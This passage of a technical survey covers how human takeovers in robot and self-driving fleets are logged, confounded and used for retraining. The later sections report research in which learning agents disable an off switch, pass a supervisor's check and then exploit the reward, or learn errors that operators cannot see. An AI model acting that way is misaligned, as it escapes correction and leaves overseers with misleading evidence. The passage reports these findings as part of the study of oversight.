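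Over two rounds of retraining, the share of human control fell by 23.3 per cent, more than twice the reduction with Sirius. When operators respond to alarms, this share can also fall because the detector misses more failures. Missed failures probably aren't the main explanation here, because the success rate rose over the same rounds.

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) tested a system of the same name on a two-armed robot. The system examines the action the policy is about to take as well as the camera images. It searches the training recordings for similar images and checks whether the robot acted similarly in those moments. If the images or the planned actions match too poorly twice in a row, the operator takes over. The software keeps comparing the policy's proposals with the recordings and returns control to the policy once they match again. Tang and Zhi set the limits for a poor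 match using six expert demonstrations kept out of training.

They tested the detection on one step of one task, opening the lid of a box. In ten attempts they moved the box by 5 centimetres so that the robot would miss it, and in another ten they left everything in place:

| Method | Failures caught | Undisturbed attempts with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 0% |
| AutoIntervene without the image check | 0% | 0% |
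| AutoIntervene without the action check | 90% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger | 80% | 90% |

LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger are earlier methods that Tang and Zhi adapted to their robot. AutoIntervene's result is encouraging but covers only one kind of fault. Even for that fault, a detector that misses a quarter of all failures would catch ten out of ten about 6 per cent of the time. An alarm counted as correct up to three seconds after the failed grasp, so a perfect score doesn't mean the takeovers were prompt.

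In a second test, Tang and Zhi lowered the object while keeping its appearance similar. The full system caught every failure, but a version that didn't track progress through the task caught only 30 per cent. This kind of detector measures how familiar a situation is, and the robot could repeat the failed grasp without ever looking unusual.

Across seven tasks, AutoIntervene's policies succeeded in an average of 80.0 per cent of trials after two rounds of retraining, up from 30.9 per cent. Policies trained on human-initiated takeovers reached 68.6 per cent and used more operator time. Tang and Zhi attribute the difference mainly to when control was handed back, since people tended to keep steering after the problem was over. The comparison doesn't show which method missed fewer errors. AutoIntervene trains only on the operator's segments from successful attempts, so the policy doesn't learn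 to imitate its own missed errors, but it also gets no corrections for them.

Results for other detectors vary widely. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports an accuracy of about 74 per cent on physical robots. When Yu and colleagues tried a related detector on their own tasks, it raised alarms in most of the successful attempts. They suspect that the starting positions varied too much for it to work well. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a vision-language model to rule out harmless oddities, such as a person walking past in the background. The filter removed false alarms but also rejected a few real failures.

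People miss errors partly at random, so another operator may catch the same mistake next week. But a detector tends to miss the same kind of failure on every robot, and that kind may never be labelled. Training the detector on takeovers doesn't solve this. Sa and colleagues measured a 95 per cent detection rate, but only on mistakes that an operator had caught. If operators catch 80 per cent of all errors, the detector's true rate could be from 76 to 96 per cent, depending on how many of the errors people miss it detects.

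A detector can also miss the same things the policy misses. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 97 in which a vehicle ahead was plainly visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded signals. A monitor that relied on those signals could have missed the danger the driver saw.

One way to find such errors is to have operators watch randomly chosen robots that haven't raised an alarm. If 0.5 per cent of these robots' attempts are failures, an operator would have to watch about 200 attempts to find one. This is slow, but it gives an estimate of the failure rate that doesn't depend on the detector.

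### Recording who was watching

If a fleet recorded which stretches people watched, it could separate them from the rest. In the example with 10,000 stretches, people watched 2,000 and took over in 80. The remaining 1,920 watched stretches contain 20 errors, or 1.0 per cent, while the 8,000 unwatched ones contain 400, or 5.0 per cent. A training method could treat the watched stretches without a takeover as probably good and the unwatched ones as unlabelled. If people watch the difficult sites more closely, the two groups will also differ in how hard the work was.

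The record could take several forms:

- A roster shows which operator was responsible for a robot. It is cheap to keep, but the operator may have been busy with another robot or away from the desk.
- A log of open video streams shows that the picture was on somebody's screen. It is a better sign of attention with one large window than with twelve small ones.
- Gaze tracking shows where the operator was looking. It comes closest to attention, but a person can look straight at an error without recognising it, or watch a camera view that doesn't show it yet, like the overhead view at Sa and colleagues' sandwich station.

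Separating watched from unwatched stretches is much less useful when attention is measured poorly. Suppose the roster lists an operator for 4,000 stretches, but the operator watched only half of them. After the 80 stretches with takeovers are removed, 3,920 remain, and 120 of them (3.1 per cent) contain an error. That is about three times the error rate among stretches without a takeover that the operator actually watched.

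Methods that model the operator's decision could use a record of when somebody was watching. Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE assumes that a person oversees the robot throughout, so it counts every step without a takeover as evidence that the operator expected acceptable behaviour. Multiplying its predicted takeover probability by the chance $w_t$ that somebody was watching at time $t$ would correct this. When $w_t$ is 0, the model predicts no takeover whatever the robot does, so a step without a takeover has no effect on how the takeover prediction is trained.

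Even perfect gaze data would only establish $w$. To estimate $d$, fleet managers could copy Tang and Zhi's test by deliberately creating harmless faults, such as a box 5 centimetres out of place, and counting how often the operator takes over. Some faults would have to be subtle, and operators who know about the test may watch more carefully than usual.

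## What would have happened without the takeover

Planted faults show how often operators catch deliberate errors. In ordinary operation, operators take over before the failure they expect can happen, so nobody learns whether it would have happened without the takeover. Takeover logs therefore lack this counterfactual outcome.

The log records what happened after a takeover, but that outcome depended on both the robot and the human. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which a car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its driver-assistance system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. A short time to collision after a takeover can mean that the system left the driver little room or that the driver braked late, while a long one can mean that the driver rescued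 the situation or that nothing was wrong.

### The selective labels problem

Bail decisions create the same kind of gap. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one learns whether that person would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem*, which Lakkaraju and colleagues published in 2017, uses this example to show why it is hard to test a program that predicts who will fail to appear. The outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of all defendants.

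*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this problem to verification bias in medicine, which arises when doctors use symptoms to decide which patients get the definitive test for a disease.

These papers deal with decisions about people, so applying them to robots is an inference. The structure is similar, with takeover in place of detention. The log shows the robot's own outcome only when the operator lets it continue, which operators do when they expect it to succeed. They may also notice things the log doesn't record, such as the sound of a straining motor. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that selection bias remains a problem when an unrecorded factor influences both the decision and the outcome.

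### Bounds on the failure rate

Suppose a fleet runs 1,000 episodes. Operators take over in 100 of them, and 10 of the other 900 fail. If all the takeovers were unneeded, the robots would have failed 10 times without supervision, or in 1 per cent of episodes. If every takeover averted a failure, they would have failed 110 times, or in 11 per cent. The log fits both figures and everything in between:

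$$\frac{k}{n}\le p\le\frac{k+m}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes, $m$ the number with a takeover, $k$ the number of failures among the rest, and $p$ the unsupervised failure rate. The width of the range is $m/n$, the share of episodes with a takeover, so running the fleet for longer doesn't narrow it.

Information about the takeovers narrows the range of possible failure rates without supervision. In an example with 1,000 episodes, 100 have a takeover and 10 of the other 900 fail. If replaying the takeovers in a simulator shows that 30 averted failures, the unsupervised rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4 per cent. If the replay works for only 60 takeovers and shows that 20 of those averted failures, the rate is between 3 and 7 per cent, depending on how many of the remaining 40 averted failures. These figures assume that somebody checked the outcomes of the 900 episodes without a takeover.

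The range also makes policies harder to compare. If a new version has 40 takeovers in 1,000 episodes and fails in 20 of the others, its unsupervised failure rate is between 2 and 6 per cent. It could be better or worse than the old version, even though takeovers have fallen by 60 per cent.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which selectively labelled data can support a single figure instead of a range. A skilled robot operator tends to violate both. For robots, the first would mean that among situations that look the same in the log, the decision to take over doesn't depend on whether the robot was about to fail. The second would mean that every kind of situation has a real chance of passing without a takeover.

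When replay is impossible, experts can estimate what would have happened without the takeover. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates to evaluate predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. It evaluates predictions against real outcomes when those are certain and against expert estimates when they are not, and keeps the two evaluations separate. A fleet report could likewise list 10 known failures and, separately, the number of takeovers that reviewers believe prevented a failure. Someone other than the operator should review each takeover, since most people are reluctant to conclude that their own takeover was unnecessary.

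### Confounding by where people watch

The bounds describe a single group of episodes. Comparing groups is harder when people watch some more closely than others. Suppose robots at a hard site make an error in 10 per cent of stretches and somebody always watches, while robots at an easy site make an error in 2 per cent and somebody watches a tenth of the time. At both sites, operators take over in 80 per cent of the watched stretches that contain an error, and never in stretches without one.

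| | Hard site | Easy site | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| Share of stretches watched | 100% | 10% | 10 |
| Takeover rate | 8% | 0.16% | 50 |

The hard site's takeover rate is 50 times the easy site's, but its error rate is only five times as high. The site is a confounder because it affects both how often the robots make errors and how often someone is there to see them.

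Moving robots between the same two sites can make the policy appear to improve. If half the fleet is at each site, the overall takeover rate is 4.08 per cent and the error rate is 6 per cent. If the company then moves some robots so that only a fifth of the fleet is at the hard site, the takeover rate falls to 1.73 per cent and the error rate to 3.6 per cent. These are drops of 58 per cent and 40 per cent, with no change to the policy.

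Some software concentrates attention in this way by design. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how a few people should divide their time among many robots. Its algorithms give every robot a priority score and send each free operator to the highest-scoring robot that has no help. A robot with a score of zero gets nobody, even if an operator is idle. The version the paper proposes gives priority to robots that are stuck, in unfamiliar situations or at risk of a fault requiring a reset. In simulations with 100 robots, it earned up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of human effort as the methods it was compared with. This is a good use of scarce attention, but the number of corrections a robot receives then depends on the scoring rule as well as on the robot's mistakes.

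Other common causes can distort takeover rates in either direction:

- Operators may watch a new policy version more closely. If errors fall from 5 to 4 per cent of stretches while the watched share rises from 20 to 60 per cent, takeovers rise from 0.8 to 1.9 per cent and the better version looks worse.
- Night shifts may combine poor light with fewer staff. If errors double and the watched share halves, the takeover rate stays the same.
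- Fragile goods make operators quicker to act, as in the glass-jar example from Korkmaz and Bıyık. Takeovers would then be more frequent around glass even if the robot handled glass and plastic equally badly. A company may want its policy to be more careful with glass, but the takeover rate is not a measure of how often the robot makes mistakes with it.
- A manager may assign the most experienced operators to the most difficult robots. If those operators also wait longer before they step in, the robots will look better than they are.

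### When a failure predictor learns the site

A network that predicts takeovers from camera images will also learn which sites have people watching the robots. It can identify the site from the floor, the lighting and the shelves, and in this example the site strongly predicts whether anyone will take over.

Imagine that an off-centre approach leads to an error half the time at either site, and that a centred approach at the hard site does so 5 per cent of the time. A perfect predictor of takeovers would then give these scores:

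| Situation | True chance of an error | Predicted chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Off-centre approach, hard site | 50% | 40% |
| Centred approach, hard site | 5% | 4% |
| Off-centre approach, easy site | 50% | 4% |

The predictor gives the dangerous approach at the easy site the same score as the fairly safe one at the hard site. If the fleet sets its alarm threshold at 20 per cent, the alarm never goes off for an off-centre approach at the easy site.

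Ordinary testing won't reveal this if the test labels are also takeovers. With equal numbers of stretches from both sites, a predictor that uses only the site scores 0.75 at separating stretches with a takeover from those without, while guessing would score 0.5. The same predictor scores 0.68 when tested against the true errors. Testing each site separately reveals the problem, because the predictor then scores exactly 0.5.

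Removing the site's name from the data doesn't help when the images show which site it is. Training is also unlikely to make the model ignore the site, because the site helps predict takeovers. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the widely shared view that giving a risk model more information can do no harm. A better target would be the chance of an error given that somebody was watching, which requires a record of who was watching.

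### Replaying the disengagement

A court can't release a defendant and detain them at the same time, but a company can run its driving software again from the same starting point. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the robotaxi company Waymo does this when a test driver disengages its system:

1. A simulator starts the car from its recorded position and speed just before the disengagement. It feeds in the recorded sensor data and runs the software version that was driving at the time.
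2. The simulator checks whether the car's new path overlaps with the recorded position of any other road user.
3. If it does, a model of human collision avoidance replaces that road user's recorded path. The simulated person brakes or swerves after a plausible response time.
4. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates how severe the collision would have been.

The third step matters because other people reacted to what the operator did. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, the car begins to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the Waymo car keeps slowing. If the car behind followed its recorded path, it would drive into the Waymo car, though a real driver would probably have slowed down.

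Over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with an operator on board, Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts with other road users or objects. Another 27 disengagements ended in contact when Waymo simulated them without the operator's takeover. Two of the real contacts were worse in simulation without the operator, so they are counted as simulated, and the published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated. Without the simulations, Waymo would have missed more than half of the 47 events, including five of the eight most severe.

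Even so, more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so treating each one as an averted collision would almost always have been wrong. If this share refers to the same miles, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, and bounds based on the log alone would have run from 20 contacts to over 27,000. But many of those disengagements may have followed other kinds of poor driving, such as blocking a junction or running a red light. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company's simulated deployments also examine whether the car completes its trips and obeys traffic rules.

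Replay assumes the simulated car behaves like the real one and the simulated people behave like real people. One of Waymo's simulated collisions involved a driver going the wrong way at night. The Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour because Schwall and colleagues assumed its driver was too impaired or tired to react. A driver who swerved might have missed. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive" and note that a distracted driver could also have caused a crash the simulator didn't predict. The driver model gives only one response to each situation, although real drivers vary. It is also proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the cases with different assumptions.

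A replay that starts when the control-source flag changes may include part of the human's correction. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 per cent of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the assistance system switched off.

Waymo has to predict only a few seconds of driving. A robot arm may drop an object a minute after a poor grasp, and simulating cloth or a slipping grip for that long is probably harder. Replay is much easier when the whole task takes place in a simulator. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could redirect it once. The researchers then ran the simulation forward with and without each person's help. Novices' help was not significantly better than leaving the robot alone, and in one of the four scenarios the robot did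 better by itself.

### Asking whether the planner erred

Before using a disengagement for training, *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the driving policy had an identifiable reason to fail.

A network learns from the policy's driving history to predict where each nearby vehicle or pedestrian could be one second later. For every object in the recording, the method samples 1,000 possible positions and uses them to estimate how likely the object's actual position was. If the probability is below 0.01 per cent, the object did something the policy had rarely or never encountered. The method treats the first such moment as the point when the reason for the disengagement began. If no object behaved unusually, the method classes the disengagement as casual and discards it.

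Zhou and colleagues report that this method correctly identified 92.5 per cent of casual disengagements and 94.7 per cent of those with a cause outside the policy. The first figure comes from 2,400 frames of normal driving that they treated as if a driver had disengaged, and the second from 600 frames of simulated driving in which the car's perception missed rubbish on the road. In both tests, every case should have been discarded, so a method that discarded everything would have scored 100 per cent. Zhou and colleagues give no such rate for disengagements that followed a planning error.

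They then retrained the policy on simulated variations of the remaining cases, some of which repeat the unusual behaviour. They used fewer than 5 per cent of the cases for training and tested the policy on all of them, with these results:

| Training | Pedestrian or cyclist rushes across | Vehicle cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replay of the log | 45% collisions, 55% passed | 42% collisions, 58% passed |
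| Same method, random start of the reason | 12% collisions, 49% passed | 35% collisions, 50% passed |
| DRARL | 0% collisions, 82% passed | 6% collisions, 81% passed |

In the remaining tests, the car got stuck. The middle row shows that finding the right moment matters, because the policy hardly improved when Zhou and colleagues started training from the disengagement itself. All of this took place in a simulator, and Ren and colleagues caution that improvements there may not transfer fully to real vehicles.

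DRARL assumes that the policy fails only when other road users behave in unfamiliar ways. If a car regularly turns too wide at an ordinary junction with nothing unusual around it, the method would discard the takeovers that could correct this planning error. It would also keep a takeover in which a cyclist did something odd but the car was already braking for it. The check identifies a possible cause of failure, but one would still need a replay to know whether the policy would have failed.

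### Weighting by the chance of being watched

Inverse probability weighting, which the previous section used with propensity scores, can also correct for uneven attention between sites. Each watched stretch gets a weight of one divided by the probability that somebody would watch a stretch like it. The weight is 1 at the hard site and 10 at the easy site. With 1,000 stretches at each site, the hard site has 80 takeovers and the easy site has 1.6 on average, or 16 after weighting. The ratio is again 5, and dividing both counts by the 80 per cent detection rate gives the true totals of 100 and 20 errors.

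This correction works only if the probabilities account for everything that affects both watching and errors. If operators at the easy site tend to open a robot's video when they hear it straining, the 100 stretches they watch might contain 8 of the 20 errors instead of 2. The corrected estimate would then be 80 errors, four times too many. The estimate for the easy site also changes by 12.5 errors with each takeover more or less.

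The same idea can address the missing outcomes of takeovers. Here each uninterrupted episode gets a weight of one divided by the chance that an episode like it passes without a takeover. Divide the 1,000 episodes from the bounds example into three groups:

| Situation | Episodes | Takeovers | Failures without a takeover | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 860 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Doubtful | 80 | 40 | 6 | 12 |
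| Alarming | 60 | 60 | – | unknown |

In doubtful situations, operators take over half the time, so each failure in an uninterrupted episode counts twice. In alarming situations they always take over, so there are no uninterrupted episodes to represent this group, and the formula would divide by zero. The unsupervised failure rate is therefore between 1.6 per cent, if none of the 60 alarming episodes would have failed, and 7.6 per cent, if all of them would have.

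*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that we should expect some cases to have little or no chance of a label when the people who decide which outcomes become visible are trying to predict those same outcomes. For robots, the more reliably operators prevent serious failures, the less information the log contains about how often the policy would have caused them.

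The figure for the doubtful group is also uncertain, because doubling its failures assumes that operators chose which half to interrupt regardless of how badly the robot was doing. If they stopped the worse half, more than six of those 40 takeovers prevented a failure.

### Comparing within a site

Comparing only robots at the same site avoids some of these difficulties. If takeovers at the hard site fall from 8 to 6 per cent after an update, the difference between the two sites can't be the cause. But the comparison depends on operators watching as closely as before and taking over at the same thresholds, which is doubtful in the first days of a new version. Running both versions at the site in the same week, without telling operators which is which, would make this more plausible.

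Wang and Zhou make an even narrower comparison. They compared episodes in which a car closed on the vehicle ahead and the driver took over with others from the same drive that had a similar starting speed and no disengagement nearby. The driver, the car and much of the route are the same, but traffic and attention can still change, so the driver may have been looking at the road in one episode and at the radio in the other.

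A within-site comparison also can't estimate the difference between sites, so a company that wants to know where its robots need the most work still has to measure how much people watch the robots at each site.

### Assigning supervision at random

If operators watch randomly chosen stretches of robot operation, the watched and unwatched stretches will have the same error rate on average. The fleet's managers also know the probability that a stretch is watched, because they set it. They don't have to guess what influenced the operators' attention, as long as the operators follow the schedule and don't look at other robots when something seems wrong.

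In the two-site example, people watch 1,100 of the 2,000 stretches. If they spread that effort evenly, they watch 55 per cent of the stretches at each site and record 44 takeovers at the hard site and 8.8 at the easy one, which is the correct ratio of 5. But the total falls from about 82 takeovers to 53, so operators catch roughly a third fewer errors, and 45 per cent of the work at the hard site goes unwatched. Operators would miss fewer errors if most attention were assigned by need and a small share reserved for robots chosen at random. Hoque and colleagues used random allocation only as a baseline, but its known probabilities would make it useful for measurement.

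Fleets can also assign operators to episodes at random. Suppose the cautious and tolerant operators from the earlier example had supervised randomly chosen episodes, and the cautious one would have stopped every episode that the tolerant one stopped. The cautious operator's 116 extra takeovers then caught 35 errors, so about 30 per cent of those takeovers were needed. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences between judges in a similar way. The comparison can't show whether the cautious operator's other 69 takeovers were needed, because both operators would have stopped those episodes.

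### Letting the robot fail

The only direct way to observe what would have happened without a takeover is to let the robot continue. Operators could press a button to request control, and the software could refuse one request in five at random. If it refused 20 of the 100 takeovers in the bounds example and the robot then failed 6 times, about 30 per cent of the takeovers were needed, which again gives an overall failure rate of 4 per cent. With only 20 trials, the plausible range for the overall rate is roughly 2.5 to 6.2 per cent, still much narrower than the bounds of 1 to 11 per cent.

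Letting the robot continue without a takeover is acceptable only where failure would do little harm, such as when an arm might drop a foam block onto a mat. It would be reckless with a car in traffic, a robot near people or a tray of glasses. Even a minor failure can damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its original plan can't continue, as Gao and colleagues note in their survey. Results from minor failures also may not apply to serious ones. A policy that usually recovers from a poor grip on foam may not recover from a poor grip on glass, where operators always take over.

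*FailPoint-X* describes a simulated benchmark that lets the policy fail before a human takes over. An annotator marks the interval in which each failure began. For each failure chosen for training, software picks ten random moments from that interval. The simulator restores the exact state at each moment, and the operator takes over from there. Each takeover therefore starts from a run that is known to have ended in failure. But because the software chooses when the takeovers happen, the data don't show when a person would have taken over, or how often they would have done so unnecessarily.

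## Repeated retraining on takeover labels

Fleet operators repeatedly deploy a policy, collect takeovers and retrain on them. Each new policy makes mistakes of its own. To test whether the repetition helps, Ai and colleagues compared four rounds of 25 episodes, with retraining after each, against a single batch of 100 episodes collected with the original policy. With human-gated DAgger, the four-round version's success rate was 3.6 percentage points higher on the simulated strawberry task and 10 points higher on the fridge-and-radio task, although the single-batch score on the second task had a standard deviation of almost 15 points across evaluation runs. Repetition probably helps because later corrections address the updated policy's remaining failures.

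But the loop also repeats any mismatch between takeovers and errors. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup in two ways. The first grip fails in 10 per cent of attempts, and the operator catches 90 per cent of these failures because the cup visibly slips. The second fails in 20 per cent of attempts because the robot squeezes too hard, and the operator catches only 20 per cent of these failures. The first grip therefore leads to takeovers in 9 per cent of attempts and the second in 4 per cent. A method that penalises takeovers will favour the second grip, even though it fails twice as often.

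The takeover rate depends on how often the robot makes errors, how often the operator steps in when it does, and how often the operator steps in when it doesn't. A policy can therefore lower the rate by making fewer errors, making errors that are harder to see, or avoiding harmless behaviour that alarms the operator. The penalty is the same in all three cases, so training will tend towards whichever change is easiest to learn.

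### The car that stayed at its starting point

Doing nothing may be the easiest way to avoid takeovers, and a simulated car in *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) learned to do this. A person with seven years of driving experience supervised the car and pressed a paddle beside the steering wheel to take over. The method, also called HAIM-DRL, gives no reward for driving. Its value function learns to score the human's action above the one it replaced, much as in PVP, and a separate cost discourages actions that lead to a takeover.

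That cost comes from HACO, a method introduced in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022). It depends on how far the car's action $a^{\text{car}}$ differs from the human's action $a^{\text{human}}$:

$$C = 1-\frac{a^{\text{car}}\cdot a^{\text{human}}}{\|a^{\text{car}}\|\,\|a^{\text{human}}\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two actions point in the same direction and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose an action consists of a steering value and an acceleration value, where negative acceleration means braking. If the car chooses (0.1, 0.8) and the human chooses (0.1, −0.8), the cost is 1.97. If the car chooses (0.2, 0.6) and the human chooses (0.3, 0.5), the cost is 0.02. HAIM-DRL applies this cost only at the first step of the takeover.

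Huang and colleagues then changed parts of the method and tested the resulting policies without a supervisor:

| Version | Test drives completed | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Cost scaled by disagreement | 85% | 0.76 |
| Constant cost of 1 per takeover | 2% | 0.44 |
| No takeover cost | 2% | 1.05 |
| Scaled cost, with fewer but longer takeovers | 40% | 0.87 |

With the constant cost, the car learned to stay where it started. Huang and colleagues report that it did not move during testing, although its 2 per cent success rate suggests that it moved at least occasionally. This version had the fewest collisions of the four, so a company that looked only at takeovers and collisions would have rated it the best.

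Huang and colleagues suspect that the timing of the takeovers caused this. As the HACO paper explains, a person usually takes over some time after the faulty action, so the cost falls on a later action. By then the car may already be braking correctly. A constant cost penalises that braking in full, and a car that never moves avoids the cost. The scaled cost is close to zero if the car and the human are both braking at the takeover. But cosine similarity doesn't measure how hard each one brakes, so the cost is also zero when the car brakes gently and the human has to brake as hard as possible.

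Removing the cost caused the opposite problem, and the car tended to drive straight towards the edge of the road. The value function describes the car and the human driving together, so a state just before a takeover has a high value because good driving follows. Training can therefore favour actions that bring the human in. PVP also gives a high value to the step that causes a takeover, though this isn't certain to cause the same failure.

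The evidence for both failures is limited, since Huang and colleagues ran each altered version only once, with one participant. They say both results agree with earlier findings, including those on HACO.

### How learning algorithms respond to overrides

A takeover can change what a policy learns even when it carries no penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though the outdoor job matters more. Rain caused the shutdowns, not any mistake by the robot.

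Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the data can also introduce a bias. In a takeover log, deleting interrupted attempts would leave only those that the operator let continue.

Whether the robot learns to stay indoors depends on how its algorithm estimates the value of an action. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, use these targets:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\\
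\text{Sarsa:}\quad & r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{executed}})
\end{aligned}
$$

Q-learning assumes the best available action comes next, even if a person then does something else. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, even if a person imposed it. Without discounting, Q-learning would value the trip outside at 1 and Sarsa would value it at 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually behaves as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, as long as the interruptions still let it try every action in every situation often enough. A small change to Sarsa gives it the same property.

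Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any rule for changing a policy's actions. They found three kinds of response:

- Q-learning ignores the changes and learns what would be best without them.
- Standard Sarsa takes future overrides into account but ignores the chance of one at the current step. It can therefore learn to avoid situations in which people tend to step in.
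- Methods that try out whole policies and keep the ones with the highest total reward adapt fully. They can also learn to choose actions that don't trigger an override.

In a small simulated world with an off switch, Sarsa and a whole-policy search both learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning left it alone. In another test, a supervisor checked each policy in simulation before letting it do the real task. The whole-policy search found a policy that behaved properly in the check and then exploited a flaw in the real task's reward. The search favored policies that passed the check because they received more reward, although nobody had programmed it to deceive the supervisor.

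An algorithm that ignores human overrides will also fail to account for damage to the robot's motors, because both change the robot's actions in the same way.

These guarantees do not prevent takeover avoidance when the takeover itself is penalized, as in RLIF, because the penalty is then part of the task and even Q-learning will learn to avoid it. The proofs are also limited to small problems in which the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action, whereas a robot policy relies on neural networks.

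The distinction still matters for large robot policies. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALOE* that a robot's stored data mix old policies with human corrections, so a value function fitted to the data describes a mixture that no single policy could carry out. If a person often rescues the robot after a poor grasp, the grasp can look better than it would be for the robot alone. ALOE therefore estimates an action's value by assuming that the current policy will choose the next action, regardless of which action was logged. Langlois and Everitt call a simple version of this method "virtual Sarsa", and in their analysis it ignores overrides.

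ALOE had the highest success rate on all four real tasks, including folding laundry and assembling a phone, with 60 trials per task. That comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling human corrections differently.

### How operators change between rounds

As retraining changes the policy, an operator's takeover threshold may also rise with experience. Someone who has watched a robot recover from small mistakes for weeks may let the next one pass. Zhu and colleagues raised the target tolerance over time in their driving tests to model this, but they assumed the change rather than measuring it. The experienced participants who left a robot alone for longer than novices did were different people from the novices, so that result doesn't show anyone's threshold rising either.

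Familiarity can also make people step in more, as Schwager and colleagues saw when drivers got used to the speed-control function.

These effects are hard to separate in Ai and colleagues' study of three operators. One operator was in control for 34.6 per cent of the first round but, assuming the rounds were equally long, averaged about 12.6 per cent over the next two, compared with 9.7 and 13.9 per cent for the other two operators. That person may have become more relaxed, or their larger number of corrections may have improved the policy faster. The policy and the operator changed at the same time, so the percentages alone can't show which explanation is right.

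Engineers could separate the two by bringing back the original policy for a few randomly chosen episodes in every round, without telling the operators. If the tasks and conditions stayed the same, and an operator stopped the original policy in 8 per cent of episodes at first but 4 per cent three months later, the operator must have changed. Repeating the planted faults described earlier would similarly show how many errors the operator still catches.

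Changes in how people intervene can also affect the next policy. When the participant in the HAIM-DRL study took over less often but for longer, the trained car completed only 40 per cent of its test drives. This was again a single run, but it suggests that the pattern of takeovers matters as well as the amount of human driving.

### Two explanations for the same fall

Suppose takeovers fall from 8 to 4 per cent of episodes, and that operators never take over unnecessarily. At the start, the robot makes an error in 10 per cent of episodes and operators catch 80 per cent of them. The fall has at least two possible explanations:

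| | Before | Errors halve | Detection halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an error | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Errors that lead to a takeover | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Takeovers | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Uncaught errors | 2% | 1% | 6% |

Uncaught errors fall by half in one case and triple in the other, but the takeover rate is 4 per cent in both. Collecting more episodes would only make the estimate of that rate more precise.

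If managers see fewer takeovers and give each operator a second robot to watch, the operator may catch only half as many errors on each robot, even with no change in trust. Takeovers then fall again, which seems to justify adding a third robot.

The next round of training increases the difference. If detection has halved, 6.3 per cent of the episodes without a takeover contain an error, up from 2.2 per cent. A method that imitates uncorrected behaviour will copy more mistakes and have half as many corrections to offset them.

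Even a perfectly consistent operator can catch a smaller share of errors over time. Suppose that obvious errors occur in 8 per cent of episodes and subtle ones in 2 per cent, and that the operator catches 95 and 20 per cent of them, as in the earlier example. If each round of retraining halves the obvious errors but leaves the subtle ones alone because they produce so few labels, the rates develop like this:

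| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Takeovers | Uncaught errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 8% | 2% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 80% |
| After one round | 4% | 2% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 70% |
| After two rounds | 2% | 2% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 58% |
| After three rounds | 1% | 2% | 1.35% | 1.65% | 45% |

Takeovers fall by 83 per cent, but uncaught errors fall by only about 18 per cent. The policy has improved, but mostly in ways that reduce the operator's work, and more than half of the remaining errors now go uncaught.

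### Takeovers and unassisted success over several rounds

In Ai and colleagues' experiments, takeovers fell as the policies improved. Averaged over eight tasks, six of them on real robots, takeovers per episode fell by 63.4 per cent between the first and fourth rounds, and the time under human control per episode fell by 72.0 per cent. In separate trials where nobody could take over, average success rose from 25.6 per cent for the starting policies to 93.9 per cent for the final ones, so more tolerant operators couldn't have caused that rise.

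Unassisted failures fell by 92 per cent, far more than takeovers did. The comparison isn't exact, because the fourth round of takeovers came from policies retrained three times, whereas the final trials tested them after a fourth retraining. Operators may also have kept stepping in when the policy would have managed alone.

Unassisted trials after every round can also reveal setbacks. On the simulated strawberry task, Ai and colleagues measured these success rates:

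| Training method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
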